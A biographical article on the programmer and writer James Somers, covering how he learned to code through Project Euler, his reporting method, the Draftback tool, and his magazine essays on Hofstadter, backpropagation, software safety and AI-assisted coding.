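# James Somers: programmer and writer on software and artificial intelligence

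## How James Somers learned to program and to report

James Somers is a New York programmer and magazine writer who reports on computing, biology and artificial intelligence. His articles have appeared in The New Yorker, The Atlantic and MIT Technology Review, and since 2018 he has also worked at the trading firm Jane Street. Readers of AI journalism most likely know him from his 2013 Atlantic profile of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, or from two New Yorker essays, "A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft" and "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking". According to Matter's short online profile, *James Somers*, the essay on coding started a wide discussion about the future of programming.

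Somers often writes about neural networks and large language models. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine its behaviour. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Somers came to these subjects as a working programmer who had taught himself to program only after years of failing at it.

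### Textbooks and puzzles

He told that story in a 2011 essay for The Atlantic's website, *How I Failed, Failed, and Finally Succeeded at Learning How to Code*. In a passage that Lifehacker reprinted, he asks his mother to drive him to the mall for Ivor Horton's *Beginning Visual C++ 6*, a 1,181-page book that weighed 4.6 pounds. He burned out after a week. *Learning to Hack*, his undated proposal for a programming course at Pingry, a school where he had taken physics, gives a fuller version. He recalls slogging through four chapters and quitting in the fifth, when he was reading each sentence three or four times. By his junior year of high school he had been through seven books and three programming languages, and his best program added fractions and printed square roots.

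For a while he suspected that he had the wrong kind of brain. In other readers' excerpts, the essay concludes that the books were bad and that he "should have just played". He eventually played with Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems to solve with short programs. *Project Euler and Self Directed Learning* (2013), a blog post retelling the essay, identifies the site's creator, Colin Hughes, as a British maths teacher. The site accepts or rejects each answer. A solver's program should finish within a minute, and a correct answer opens a forum where more experienced programmers show how they solved the problem.

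Problem 1 is to find the sum of all the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000. In the example that comes with it, the multiples below 10 are 3, 5, 6 and 9, which add up to 23. A beginner can write a program that checks each number from 1 to 999 and adds it to a running total if it is divisible by 3 or 5. The programmer Pendleton (2011), in *Project Euler*, a blog post about the essay, did this with a three-line loop in C. The total is 233,168.

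A beginner might add the sum of the multiples of 3 below 1,000, which is 166,833, to the sum of the multiples of 5, which is 99,500, and submit 266,333. This method works on the practice case, where 18 plus 5 is 23. On the real problem the site rejects the answer, and the beginner has to work out that 15, 30, 45 and every other multiple of 15 were counted twice. Those multiples add up to 33,165, and subtracting them once gives 233,168. The beginner has found a bug without a teacher or an assigned chapter on loops or conditions.

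Somers calls this learning from the bottom up, and his example is Problem 14. The task is to find which starting number below a million gives the longest chain when each even number is halved, each odd number is tripled and increased by one, and the chain stops at 1. Most chains run to about a hundred steps, so the obvious program needs some hundred million steps, too many for a home computer of the time to finish in a minute. But someone who tries a few chains by hand sees that 12 goes to 6, 3 and 10, while 13 goes to 40, 20 and 10, and that both then take the same six steps to 1. The program should therefore keep a table of the chain lengths it has already found, so that it doesn't repeat those steps. Python has such a table built in, based on a structure called a hash table, and the student learns about it when they already have a use for it.

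In *Learning to Hack*, Somers reports watching a complete beginner solve Problem 1 in just over an hour, including the time to install Python, and then spend most of that week's free time on the next ten or so. In the 2011 essay, as Pendleton quotes it, he allows three hours and says that all it takes is "a little hunger". Pendleton liked the essay but read it as a description of people with an aptitude, and added that programming takes a lot of practice. Somers's own experience doesn't show whether the puzzles would work for other beginners, because he came to them after seven books and may have retained some of what he read.

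### Boxes on a page

Somers was soon programming for a living. When he wrote the Pingry proposal, he had a summer job with the University of Michigan's complex systems group, moving its software from Java to Python. In *Writing, Technically* (2021), an episode of Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads, he described his first job, at a consultancy that built websites with Ruby on Rails, a popular set of ready-made tools for the language Ruby. The firm prided itself on test-driven development, in which the programmer first writes an automatic check and then writes code to pass it, a method that must have felt familiar to someone raised on Project Euler.

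By February 2013 he was an engineer at Rap Genius, the lyrics-annotation site later renamed Genius, where he published *Heroku's Ugly Secret*, what amounts to a piece of investigative reporting. The Register (2013) reported that Rap Genius was paying the hosting company Heroku $20,000 a month. Heroku rented out computing in units called dynos, each of which could serve one request at a time for a typical Rails site. Somers wrote that Heroku had quietly stopped sending each request to an idle dyno and had begun choosing dynos at random. When half the dynos are busy, random choice leaves about half of new requests waiting while other dynos sit idle.

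Heroku apologised the next day in *Bamboo Routing Performance* and admitted that performance had degraded over three years. Its follow-up, *Routing Performance Update*, said that the company had chosen random assignment only for its newer system; on the older one, routing had drifted towards randomness as Heroku added machines. Somers was right about the effect, but he had attributed it to a redesign, whereas Heroku described it as a gradual side effect on the older system. Heroku later maintained that its router worked as designed, though it conceded that faulty reports of waiting times had made the delays very hard for customers to diagnose.

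Four months after that post, he asked in the magazine Aeon whether work like his was worth much. This account relies on excerpts from the essay that others published. The Dish's *Web Developers* (2013) quoted his description of most web development as "putting boxes on a page", in which users put words and pictures into one box, a database stores them, and they come out in another. He did this with Rails, which he had not made; he had only read the manual. In *It's a good time to know Ruby on Rails* (2013), a MetaFilter discussion thread, readers quoted him saying that he had become a chief technical officer at 21, and that he and his friends were kids playing with tools that adults had given them, such as the transistor and Unix. The Billfold's *A Developer Looks in a Mirror* (2013) highlighted his underlying question of what he gave back for all the work by other people that kept him fed.

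Some programmers disagreed with Somers. One reader of The Dish, a web developer since the late 1990s, answered that he had described a small part of the trade, and that reading a manual no more makes someone a developer than reading a law book makes someone an attorney. Another pointed to FizzBuzz, a hiring exercise that, much like Problem 1, involves divisibility by 3 and 5, and that a surprising number of applicants fail. Their failure counts against Somers's claim two years earlier that anyone who wanted the answer could find it in an afternoon. But his main complaint still stands, because the scarcity of skill explains why employers pay well for boxes and is little evidence that the boxes are worth making.

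### A course in reporting

According to the summary in Longform's *Are Coders Worth It?* (2013), the Aeon essay also contrasted cushy programming jobs with the poor prospects in writing. By then Somers had been working as a writer for more than two years. In *The McPhee method*, Somers (2025) recalls teaching himself to report over six or seven articles, each of which took a little more nerve. He wrote the first two from his own ideas and from books. For the third he took a flying lesson, and for the fourth he spent a day beside a friend who traded derivatives. For the fifth he interviewed a stranger by phone. For the seventh, which he calls the real leap, he rode along with his old driving instructor, whom he had met only briefly years before, and afterwards they pulled over to talk about the instructor's life and work.

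The Atlantic pieces listed on his website fit this sequence if read from the bottom up. That order makes the 2011 essay on learning to code the fifth piece, and the stranger on the phone was very likely Colin Hughes.

Somers next got an assignment to profile Hofstadter for The Atlantic's print edition, on spec, meaning without a promise to publish. He was well prepared. On his website, Somers keeps an annotated list of the books he has read since his first day at college, roughly in order. The fourth is Eric Baum's *What is Thought?*, a computational theory of mind, and the ninth is *The Mind's I*, an anthology by Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He singles out two pieces in the anthology: the paper in which Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its conversation, and John Searle's argument that a computer can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding them.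 He recommends Searle's paper "especially" for Hofstadter's response. At least five more of Hofstadter's books appear later in the list, and in March 2009 Somers blogged about Metacat, a program from Hofstadter's circle that models analogy-making, or seeing one situation as like another.

His notes show that he read Hofstadter critically. He found *I Am a Strange Loop* softer and less satisfying than the earlier books. He wrote that a collection on the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem", the question of how a physical brain gives rise to experience, "chipped away at my staunch materialism". It left him more open to a view he had first thought almost laughable.

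The same list includes *The John McPhee Reader*, and Somers remarks there that when he grows up he would like to be a modified John McPhee. McPhee is a New Yorker writer known for long factual articles on subjects such as oranges and geology. Somers had no clear idea how to carry out the Hofstadter assignment, so he copied McPhee's working method, which the book's editor, William Howarth, describes in two or three pages of the introduction. Somers has used it ever since.

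Somers follows McPhee in doing all his reporting before he starts writing. McPhee would spend months around a subject and stop only when he began hearing the same stories for the third time. Somers puts everything he gathers into one long file, under headings that give the source of each note, and does little other sorting. For a profile of two Google programmers, the file reached 190,000 words, much of it transcripts and excerpts. Unlike McPhee, who avoided tape recorders, Somers records most conversations because so many of them are technical.

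Then he rereads the file and looks for the scenes and sections it might support. McPhee wrote each section's name on a card and moved the cards around a table until the order worked, for instance until nothing depended on a fact the reader hadn't yet learned. He marked every useful note with the code of its section, cut up the pages, filed the pieces in folders, and repeated the process within each folder. In the 1980s a friend at Princeton wrote software to do the cutting. Somers sorted his notes by cut and paste until about 2021, when he realized that McPhee, at ninety, had better software than he did. He then built a "McPhee mode" for the text editor Emacs, which sends a note to its section with one or two keystrokes.

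He drafts only after this, usually over five or six nights, one section a night. He starts with what he calls pseudowriting, a mixture of finished sentences, fragments and square brackets that mark missing facts. In the opening of an article on avalanches, he left a bracket for the season's snowfall and later filled in twenty-two feet. Somers's case for the method is partly psychological. Shuffling cards is more pleasant than facing a frightening blank page, and spreading the hard decisions over weeks makes them hardly feel like decisions.

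### Draftback

In the 2021 interview Somers said that a sentence can go wrong in more ways than a line of code can, but that good programmers and good writers are both willing to revise work they had supposedly finished. He wanted to show readers the revision they never see, and in November 2014, while he was at Genius, he released Draftback, a Chrome extension that replays the writing of any Google Doc keystroke by keystroke.

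In *How I Reverse Engineered Google Docs To Play Back Any Document’s Keystrokes*, Somers (2014) traces the idea of replaying a writer's keystrokes to 2009, when the essayist and investor Paul Graham let people watch him compose an essay in an online editor called Etherpad. Somers built two editors of his own with better playback, but concluded that no good writer would ever use them. He then turned to Google Docs. He spent days studying its scrambled code, and got an eye ulcer in the process, before he noticed that the page sent Google small messages whenever he typed. One was, in effect, an instruction to insert a full stop at position 24. Google needed these messages so that several people could edit a document at once, and it had been keeping them since about May 2010.

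His boss suggested looking in the ordinary revision-history menu. Somers found a request there that fetched a numbered range of changes, and when he widened the range, he got the whole history. Draftback starts from an empty list of characters and applies each insertion and deletion in turn. Because it gives every character a permanent label, it can also trace a finished phrase back through cutting and pasting to the moment someone typed it. The Atlantic article about the flying lesson, begun the day after Christmas in 2010, had 39,154 revisions.

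A chart he made with the tool and published in 2014 is close to the account he gave eleven years later of how he works. It shows that he began one of his articles with many thousands of words of notes, then made a slow pass over the top of the piece and two faster passes further down.

Somers hoped that playback would correct the belief, which he thought harmful, that good writers are simply talented. He told FiveThirtyEight, in an interview that Wei quotes, that teachers know how to improve a violinist or a pitcher because they can watch the performance, but nobody can usefully look over a writer's shoulder. He had imagined a famous critic publishing an annotated replay for fans and English classes. By his count, Draftback has more than 300,000 users, most of them teachers and students. In *Draftback to the Future*, a teacher describes students who could say little about their own writing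 except that they had procrastinated, and hopes that a replay will give them something more specific to discuss.

The Rumpus' *Technology Never Forgets* (2015) reported that FiveThirtyEight's Chadwick Matlin saw a darker use for Draftback, since anyone who can edit a document can look through its past. Somers had noticed that people were surprised, and perhaps a little unnerved, to learn this. In the post that launched Draftback, he asked users not to pry into documents whose owners did not know this was possible.

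## Magazine reporting on AI and software, 2013 to 2018

Somers's first article in print was "The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think", a profile of Douglas Hofstadter in the November 2013 issue of The Atlantic. On his website, Somers introduces it by asking whether the best ideas in artificial intelligence might be "yellowing in a drawer in Bloomington", the Indiana town where Hofstadter teaches. Hofstadter became famous with *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book that draws on logic, art and music to explain how a self can arise in a physical brain. He then drifted away from a field more concerned with results than with minds. This account of the profile relies on passages quoted by other sites.

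### Letter strings

The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) reproduces Somers's explanation of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. For each legal move, the machine worked through the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It scored the resulting positions and played the move that led to the best one. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider a few dozen before he had to decide. Hofstadter granted that Deep Blue played very good chess, but asked what anyone had learned from it about how Kasparov "envisions, understands a chessboard". According to the blog Chance and Necessity (2014), he had no higher opinion of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy!

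Hofstadter claimed both that nobody learns anything about human thought from these machines and that they aren't intelligent, so presenting them as intelligent is "trickery". Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, and this distinction mattered ten years later.

Hofstadter's own programs did nothing better than a person could, and Somers called them "almost ostentatiously impractical". One of them, Copycat, which Hofstadter developed with his student Melanie Mitchell, makes analogies between strings of letters. Given that abc changes to abd, for example, it has to change ijk "the same way". Hofstadter and Gabora (1989) discuss possible answers in *Synopsis of the Workshop on Humor and Cognition*. Most people say ijl, because they see the rightmost letter replaced by its successor in the alphabet. Someone more literal might replace the rightmost letter with d and get ijd. Someone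 even more literal might replace the whole string with abd, though virtually nobody does, even as a joke. All three answers fit the example, and Hofstadter wanted a program that would choose ijl for something like the reasons people do.

*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how Copycat works. It has a network of linked concepts, such as "successor" and "group", and a workspace that holds the strings. Many small agents inspect the strings, at first more or less at random. One might find that b follows a, and another that c and k are both at the right-hand end of their strings. When an agent finds an instance of a concept, the concept becomes more active, which triggers more agents to search for other instances. A number called the temperature measures how well the pieces fit together. It stays high while they fit badly, which keeps the agents'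 behaviour random, and falls as a coherent interpretation forms. The program builds its description of each string while matching the two, so a promising match can change how it describes either one.

This flexibility is useful when the target is xyz. The obvious rule fails because z has no successor, and Hofstadter deliberately did not allow wrapping around to a. But abc is at the start of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, so a solver can pair a with z and read the second string backwards. "Rightmost" then becomes "leftmost", "successor" becomes "predecessor", and the answer is wyz. Hofstadter called such changes slippages. According to Hofstadter and Gabora, few people find wyz unaided, but most agree that it is the most satisfying answer once they see it.

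Copycat was a working theory of analogy-making, but only for the 26 letters of the alphabet. Mitchell points out that its designers built the concept network by hand, that the program never learned a new concept, and that it was given both situations to compare and never had to recall a relevant one.

The mainstream researchers whom Somers interviewed mostly didn't dispute the theory. The New Atlantis quotes Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, as saying of Hofstadter's problem, "I guess I wanted to do an easier problem." Dave Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, conceded that the features such systems use are "just shadows" of what they represent. He found Hofstadter's work inspiring, but he wanted to build systems that do something, and he doubted that theories of cognition were the fastest way to get there. Chance and Necessity quotes Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, as saying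 more bluntly that academics can't sit in the bath having ideas and expect everyone to get excited. Somers observed that Hofstadter, who had tenure and a willing publisher, never had to answer a journal's reviewers.

Somers leaned towards Hofstadter. In a passage that Longreads picked out, he compared feeding billions of examples to a machine with doing calculus homework on a graphing calculator, which "works great until you need to actually understand calculus". A reader of The New Atlantis objected that academics had once derided the statistical approach too, which had delayed useful applications for decades. Mind Hacks' *Hofstadter’s digital thoughts* (2013) praised the article and raised the question of what Hofstadter thought of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

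### Hofstadter in 2023

Hofstadter gave his answer in Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, posted on 29 June 2023. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Then programs won at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began to answer hard questions and write poetry. He called it traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

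He also argued that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. A sentence generator he had written in the 1960s inserted words at random, so its words meant nothing. ChatGPT still produced nonsense at times, and he had seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. But so much of its output was coherent that he felt obliged to grant it meaning, and therefore ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. He was most puzzled that signals in these networks travel in only one direction, from input to output, because he would never have expected deep thinking from such a design.

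Hofstadter's reversal was less sudden than it looked. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post that drew attention to the interview, notes that he had publicly criticised earlier language models but had been voicing similar worries in private since at least 2014. He still held this view in June 2025, when he told Horgan in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* that all of today's AI frightened him, and compared humanity to a driver who speeds up as the fog thickens.

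So Norvig and Ferrucci were right that theories of cognition weren't the fastest way to build capable machines. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that no AI system was anywhere close to forming humanlike analogies. She later said in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could lead this far. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) writes that many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, himself included, had expected self-reference to be the secret of intelligence. The systems of 2026 can discuss themselves without anyone having had to build self-reference into them.

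Hofstadter's complaint about insight has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, beat the average human participant on most of the letter-string problems tested. The researchers had used their own intuitions to decide which answers were correct, which is unavoidable when ijd fits as well as ijl. But a high score doesn't explain how people arrive at ijl, just as Deep Blue's chess didn't explain how Kasparov thought.

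Researchers can now investigate what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer, a field called interpretability. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applies it to Hofstadter's own problem. To find which parts of a model carry the rule, the researchers transplanted internal activity from one run to another and measured how far the answer shifted. Given two worked examples, both models they studied largely solved the abc to abd rule. They had more trouble replacing the first letter with its predecessor, the change that turns xyz into wyz. Even with the rule demonstrated, one model got that letter right 23.6% of the time. Both models were small, so this figure doesn't show how well the best models would do.

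### Backpropagation

Information travels one way through a network when it is answering, which puzzled Hofstadter, but during training, information about its errors also travels backwards. Somers wrote about the method behind this, backpropagation, in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), for which he visited Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had published their paper on backpropagation in 1986. Most researchers had given up on neural networks by then, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in a 1969 book that networks with only an input and an output layer could do very little, and nobody knew how to train deeper ones. Backpropagation could train them, but computers were not fast enough until 2012, when Hinton and two students used it to beat the best image-recognition systems.

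Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to a network's error, so that each can be adjusted to reduce it. For example, a network might have one input, one middle unit and one output, with an input of 1 and weights of 0.5 and 0.8. The middle unit gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the right answer is 1 and the error is half the squared difference, the error is half of 0.6², or 0.18.

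The calculation starts at the output, which is 0.6 too low. The second weight multiplies a signal of 0.5, so its contribution is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The first weight affects the output only through the second, so its contribution is 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by a tenth of its contribution, the first from 0.5 to 0.548 and the second from 0.8 to 0.83. This raises the output to 0.548 × 0.83, or about 0.455, and lowers the error to about 0.149. Further rounds bring the output closer to 1.

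Both weights used the same 0.6, and this sharing makes the method practical. A single backward pass gives a figure for every weight, however many there are. The alternative is to nudge each weight in turn and rerun the whole network each time to measure the effect.

Somers's example is a network that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. After training on millions of labelled pictures, its lower layers respond to edges and its higher ones to shapes, though nobody programmed them to. He was also struck by networks that turn words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for France from those for Paris and adding those for Italy gives a result close to the numbers for Rome, which is an analogy, though a much simpler one than Hofstadter had in mind.

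Yet Somers suspected the boom might be nearer its end than its beginning. "It's worth asking whether we've wrung nearly all we can out of backprop," he wrote, and if so, progress might level off. The central idea was thirty years old, and most of the later gains had come from engineering. David Duvenaud, a colleague of Hinton's, compared the field to building bridges before physics, when people added pillars because the last bridge with pillars had stayed up. Neural networks were also brittle. One program captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth "The boy is holding a baseball bat". A network might need 40 million pictures to learn what a hot dog is, while a two-year-old needs one. Somers called neural networks "thoughtless fuzzy pattern recognizers", a judgement he later abandoned.

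Somers looked for the next big idea in work that hadn't yet succeeded. His friend Eyal Dechter, at MIT, had devised a procedure in which a computer experiments with small tasks, packages what it finds into reusable parts, and then experiments with those. Dechter's adviser, Joshua Tenenbaum, thought such problems would take "many, many generations". Hinton was building "capsules", modelled on columns of neurons in the brain, but they hadn't helped much so far.

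Somers's own history of backpropagation is a reason to doubt his suggestion. Computers took 26 years to become fast enough for the method, so its age was little guide to how much more researchers could do with it. Backpropagation also determines only how to change a network's weights. Researchers still have to choose what network to build, how large to make it and what to train it on. A few months before his article appeared, researchers at Google had described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

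The plateau didn't come. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Such models owe a lot to newer techniques, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This is only a partial defense of Somers, because that training also adjusts the weights by backpropagation. His point about data has aged better, since language models still learn from far more text than any child hears.

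### Software that does what it was told

In the same week of September 2017, The Atlantic published Somers's "The Coming Software Apocalypse". This account is again second-hand. Braverman (2017), in *Hidden complexity in software could be a problem*, quotes its thesis that programmers "are having a hard time keeping up with their own creations". Their tools had changed very little since the 1980s, while software was taking over more critical functions. Hot Air's *The coming software apocalypse* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Somers attributes the difficulty to having to think like a computer. He writes that someone watching an early programmer work on rows of ones and zeros couldn't have told whether the program was for artillery or tic-tac-toe.

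The failures Somers examined included failures in car controls and emergency response systems, according to getAbstract's *The Coming Software Apocalypse*, a summary of the article. *Saved (Public Feed)*, a page of bookmarks, quotes Nancy Leveson, a software-safety expert at MIT, as saying that the serious problems "have to do with requirements, not coding errors", followed by the example of the code that controls a car's throttle.

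A programmer might be asked to make a car's throttle open as far as the driver presses the accelerator. The program does exactly that and passes every test. Then a floor mat traps the accelerator, the driver brakes, and the program holds the throttle open. Every line of the code is correct, but nobody had specified what should happen when both pedals are down. With two pedals, the gap is easy to spot afterwards, but a program that depends on thirty yes-or-no conditions has more than a billion combinations of them, too many for any team to picture.

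One remedy in the article came from Bret Victor, a designer who wants programmers to see the effect of a change as they make it. With a tool that allowed this, the throttle's programmer could drag a slider for each pedal and watch the throttle move, and might well try both pedals at once. Somers says on his page of recommendations for Matter that Victor's talk "Inventing on Principle" had a huge influence on him, and that its ideas made it into widely used tools such as the Chrome browser's inspector. He had reason to like Victor's approach, because he had learned to program from a website that told him immediately whether he was right.

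In model-based design, engineers draw a diagram of a system's possible states and the events that move it between them, and a program generates the code from the diagram. A car's throttle might have a state called "following the accelerator" and another called "idling", with an arrow from the first to the second marked "brake pressed". A missing arrow in the diagram is easier to notice than a missing line among thousands of lines of code.

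In formal specification, an engineer states in mathematical language what must always be true of a system, for instance that the throttle is never open while the brake is down. A program called a model checker then searches the system's possible states for a violation. If the brake and accelerator pedals can each be up or down and the throttle can be open or closed, there are eight combinations, and the checker would soon find that the one with both pedals down and the throttle open breaks the rule. TLA+, a language devised by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, lets engineers specify and check far larger systems this way.

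Programmers have practical objections to these approaches. Plenty of software, such as a payment system, has little to look at while it runs. Diagrams of large systems can become as tangled as the code they replace, and someone still has to trust the program that turns the diagrams into code. An aircraft maker can spare the training and time that formal methods take, but most web companies can't. A checker tests only the rules that someone wrote down, so it may report no errors if the engineer never considered the trapped pedal.

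The effort required is now a weaker objection to formal verification. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying the core of a single operating system had once taken 20 person-years. Some of Claude's proofs rule out crashes from memory errors, which are among the coding mistakes that worried Leveson less.

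Somers wrote shorter pieces in these years about what computers might do for reading and writing. "Torching the Modern-Day Library of Alexandria", also in The Atlantic, is about the millions of books that Google scanned but could not show in full after a legal settlement collapsed. "The Scientific Paper Is Obsolete" is about computational notebooks, which put text, data and running code on one page so that readers can change a number and see the result, much as Victor wanted programmers to be able to do. Somers also wrote an essay on recorded speech for the magazine Nautilus, and has since returned to the subject on his blog.

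## Jane Street, The New Yorker and AI that writes code, 2018 to 2023

Somers joined Jane Street in early 2018 and had to learn OCaml, the uncommon programming language the firm uses for its core systems. In September 2021 his colleague Ron Minsky interviewed him about the job on Signals and Threads, and Somers said he was making it up as he went along. He spent about 75% of his time writing code and the rest as writer in residence, helping colleagues write and edit technical documents.

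Minsky had wanted someone in that role because the firm had grown from about 40 people to about 1,500 since he arrived, and it had never been good at writing things down. Somers remembered finding a telephone on his desk and wondering why anyone would call a programmer. Jane Street builds many of its own libraries and tools, so programmers who get stuck often can't find the answer online and call the person who owns the code. These calls leave no written record for the next person with the same question.

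Engineers usually wrote documentation just after finishing a piece of software. Somers thought this was almost the worst time to do it, because they were still thinking about how they had built it. He saw himself as a permanent outsider, "the dumbest person who can understand what I'm writing about".

### Documentation that compiles

In his first week, a colleague asked Somers to improve the manual for a tool that searches S-expressions, a way of storing data as lists inside lists. The manual was essentially a formal grammar, a set of rules defining every query the tool would accept. A newcomer can read all such rules without learning what the tool is good for. Somers found the document "inhumane" and wrote a guide built on worked examples. One such example might show a list of sales, a query for the prices, and the prices it returns.

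Minsky thought Somers was being a little unfair, because the manual's author had known it was poor, and because a long run of examples can be tedious for an expert who would learn as much from seven sentences. Somers replied that no single document can serve everyone, so a library needs several, each labelled with its intended reader. Someone who knows React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, can get a rough idea of one of Jane Street's own tools from the phrase "React for OCaml", but a beginner needs a tutorial that starts with what the browser is doing.

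He thought that even good code can need documentation. The day before the interview, he had come across a setting whose name suggested that it gave a program exclusive use of a file. A five-paragraph comment above it explained that things were more complicated, and he was very pleased to find that comment.

Much of his programming went into tools for keeping documents accurate and easy to find. One of them lets an author include code samples in ordinary text. The firm's build system compiles these samples like the rest of its code, checking them and translating them into a form the computer can run. If a guide shows how to call a function with a file's name, and the function's owner later changes it to require a date as well, the sample no longer compiles and someone has to repair the guide. On an ordinary web page, the old sample would mislead readers until somebody complained. The check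 can't detect a false sentence next to a working sample, but Somers believed that most people who return to a page because of an error will reread it and ask whether it still makes sense.

He also worked on the website that published these documents, and on an internal search engine for the firm's wiki, documents, blogs and mailing lists. The website showed authors how many people were reading their documents. Somers thought they needed the encouragement because documentation mostly helps other people, unlike tests, which make their author's own work easier. *What if writing tests was a joyful experience?*, his January 2023 post on the firm's blog, describes Jane Street's "expect tests", in which the programmer runs some code and the tool records the output in the test file. The programmer keeps the output if it looks right, and the test fails if the output later changes.

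In the interview with Minsky, he called programming delightful, "like playing a little video game", and writing painful, though he said coding could feel small compared with writing. He liked having each as a break from the other. The two were most alike in revision. When his note explaining a code change turned into a long excuse for a terrible decision, he would realise that the code was only a first draft. He also compared editing to compression, which represents data in a much shorter form that captures its regularities. He estimated that an email could be cut by about 70% without losing any information.

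### Computing in The New Yorker

The earliest New Yorker articles on Somers's website date from December 2018. This account of his work for the magazine relies on passages and summaries that others published.

"The Friendship That Made Google Huge" is a profile of Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, Google's two most senior engineers, who had worked together at a single computer for twenty years. On his website, Somers compares the engineer who isn't typing to a producer in a news anchor's ear. A blog post of excerpts, *The Friendship That Made Google Huge* (2018), includes a scene in which the two investigate a faulty search index. A search for "mailbox" found nothing, and days of reading the code revealed no mistake. When they looked at the index as raw ones and zeros, they saw the same sort of wrong digit in every misplaced word and concluded that memory chips had corrupted the data. Slashdot's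 *The Friendship That Made Google Huge* highlighted the article's case for programming in pairs. Dean said this requires a partner with a compatible way of thinking. The programmer Simon Willison (2018), in a post of the same title, ranked the profile among the best writing he had seen on complex software for a general audience.

Later that month Somers wrote about AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned a game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, a search looked ahead along those moves, and the results of the games improved the network's next estimates. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported that this one system had beaten a world-champion program in chess, shogi and Go. Somers was impressed that it could receive the rules and become the best player later the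 same day, according to a sentence quoted in Upcarta's *How the Artificial Intelligence Program AlphaZero Mastered Its Games* (2018).

Over the next few years he also wrote at length about biology, including articles on the inside of cells and the immune system's role in COVID-19.

Somers returned to AI in early 2023 with "Whispers of A.I.'s Modular Future". OpenAI had released its speech-transcription program, Whisper, as open-source code, and the programmer Georgi Gerganov had rewritten it as Whisper.cpp, which ran on Somers's laptop. As a reporter who records most of his interviews, Somers had an obvious use for the program. According to Carroll's *Is the Future of AI Something We’re Not Expecting At All?*, he was fascinated that anyone could build on something so powerful. By the time Gerganov appeared on the podcast Changelog, he had also rewritten a language model from Facebook as llama.cpp,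 which was attracting programmers even faster.

"How Will A.I. Learn Next?", from October 2023, is about where chatbots will find new knowledge. It opens with Stack Overflow, a website founded in 2008 where programmers earn points by answering one another's questions (RealClearBooks, *How Will A.I. Learn Next?*, 2023). The rest of the argument is available only second-hand, from an unsigned summary (Best of AI, *How Will A.I. Learn Next?*, 2023). According to the summary, Google had already taken visitors from such sites by displaying answers in its own search results. Language models might take the rest, leaving the sites they had learned from without visitors.

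Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that activity on Stack Overflow fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared. Breunig (2025), in *StackOverflow's LLM-Accelerated Decline*, argues that chatbots sped up a decline that was already under way. A programmer who asks a chatbot, like one who phones a colleague at Jane Street, leaves no public answer behind. But this loss needn't stop models from improving at code. A computer can run a program and check the result, so a model can learn from whether its own attempts work, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. Advice about which library to trust is harder to check this way.

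### "A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft"

A month later Somers published his essay on what GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, meant for programmers like him. He and a friend named Ben were working on a crossword project as a hobby. When they wanted a command to print a hundred random lines from a dictionary file, Somers thought about it, searched Google and made some false starts. Ben described the task to GPT-4 and got code that ran perfectly. The example proved little by itself, because the task was small and most programmers would look up how to do it.

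Slashdot's *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft* quotes Somers on the other cases, which were harder to dismiss. As a gift, Ben had fitted a speaker and a red light into a portrait of King Charles, so that a message typed on a website would flash from the crown in Morse code. He couldn't get the device to fetch new messages, and Somers doubted it was possible. GPT-4 identified a feature of the message database that made the job much simpler, and produced code that would work with the portrait's small controller. Ben also used GPT-4 to build a game of Snake, then to change it to show losing players how far they had strayed from the most efficient route. The change took about ten seconds, and Somers wasn't sure he could have made it himself.

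At first Somers was afraid to use GPT-4, and felt "somewhat unclean" about paying OpenAI twenty dollars a month for it. So the two men worked as a pair, with Ben typing and Somers suggesting what to ask. When Somers took over, he kept asking for too much at once, watching it fail and starting again. In a passage from *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft* quoted by Clark (2024), he compares the model to an instrument that one has to learn to play. He got what he wanted only after breaking his problem into small, unambiguous parts, which is much of what programmers do anyway.

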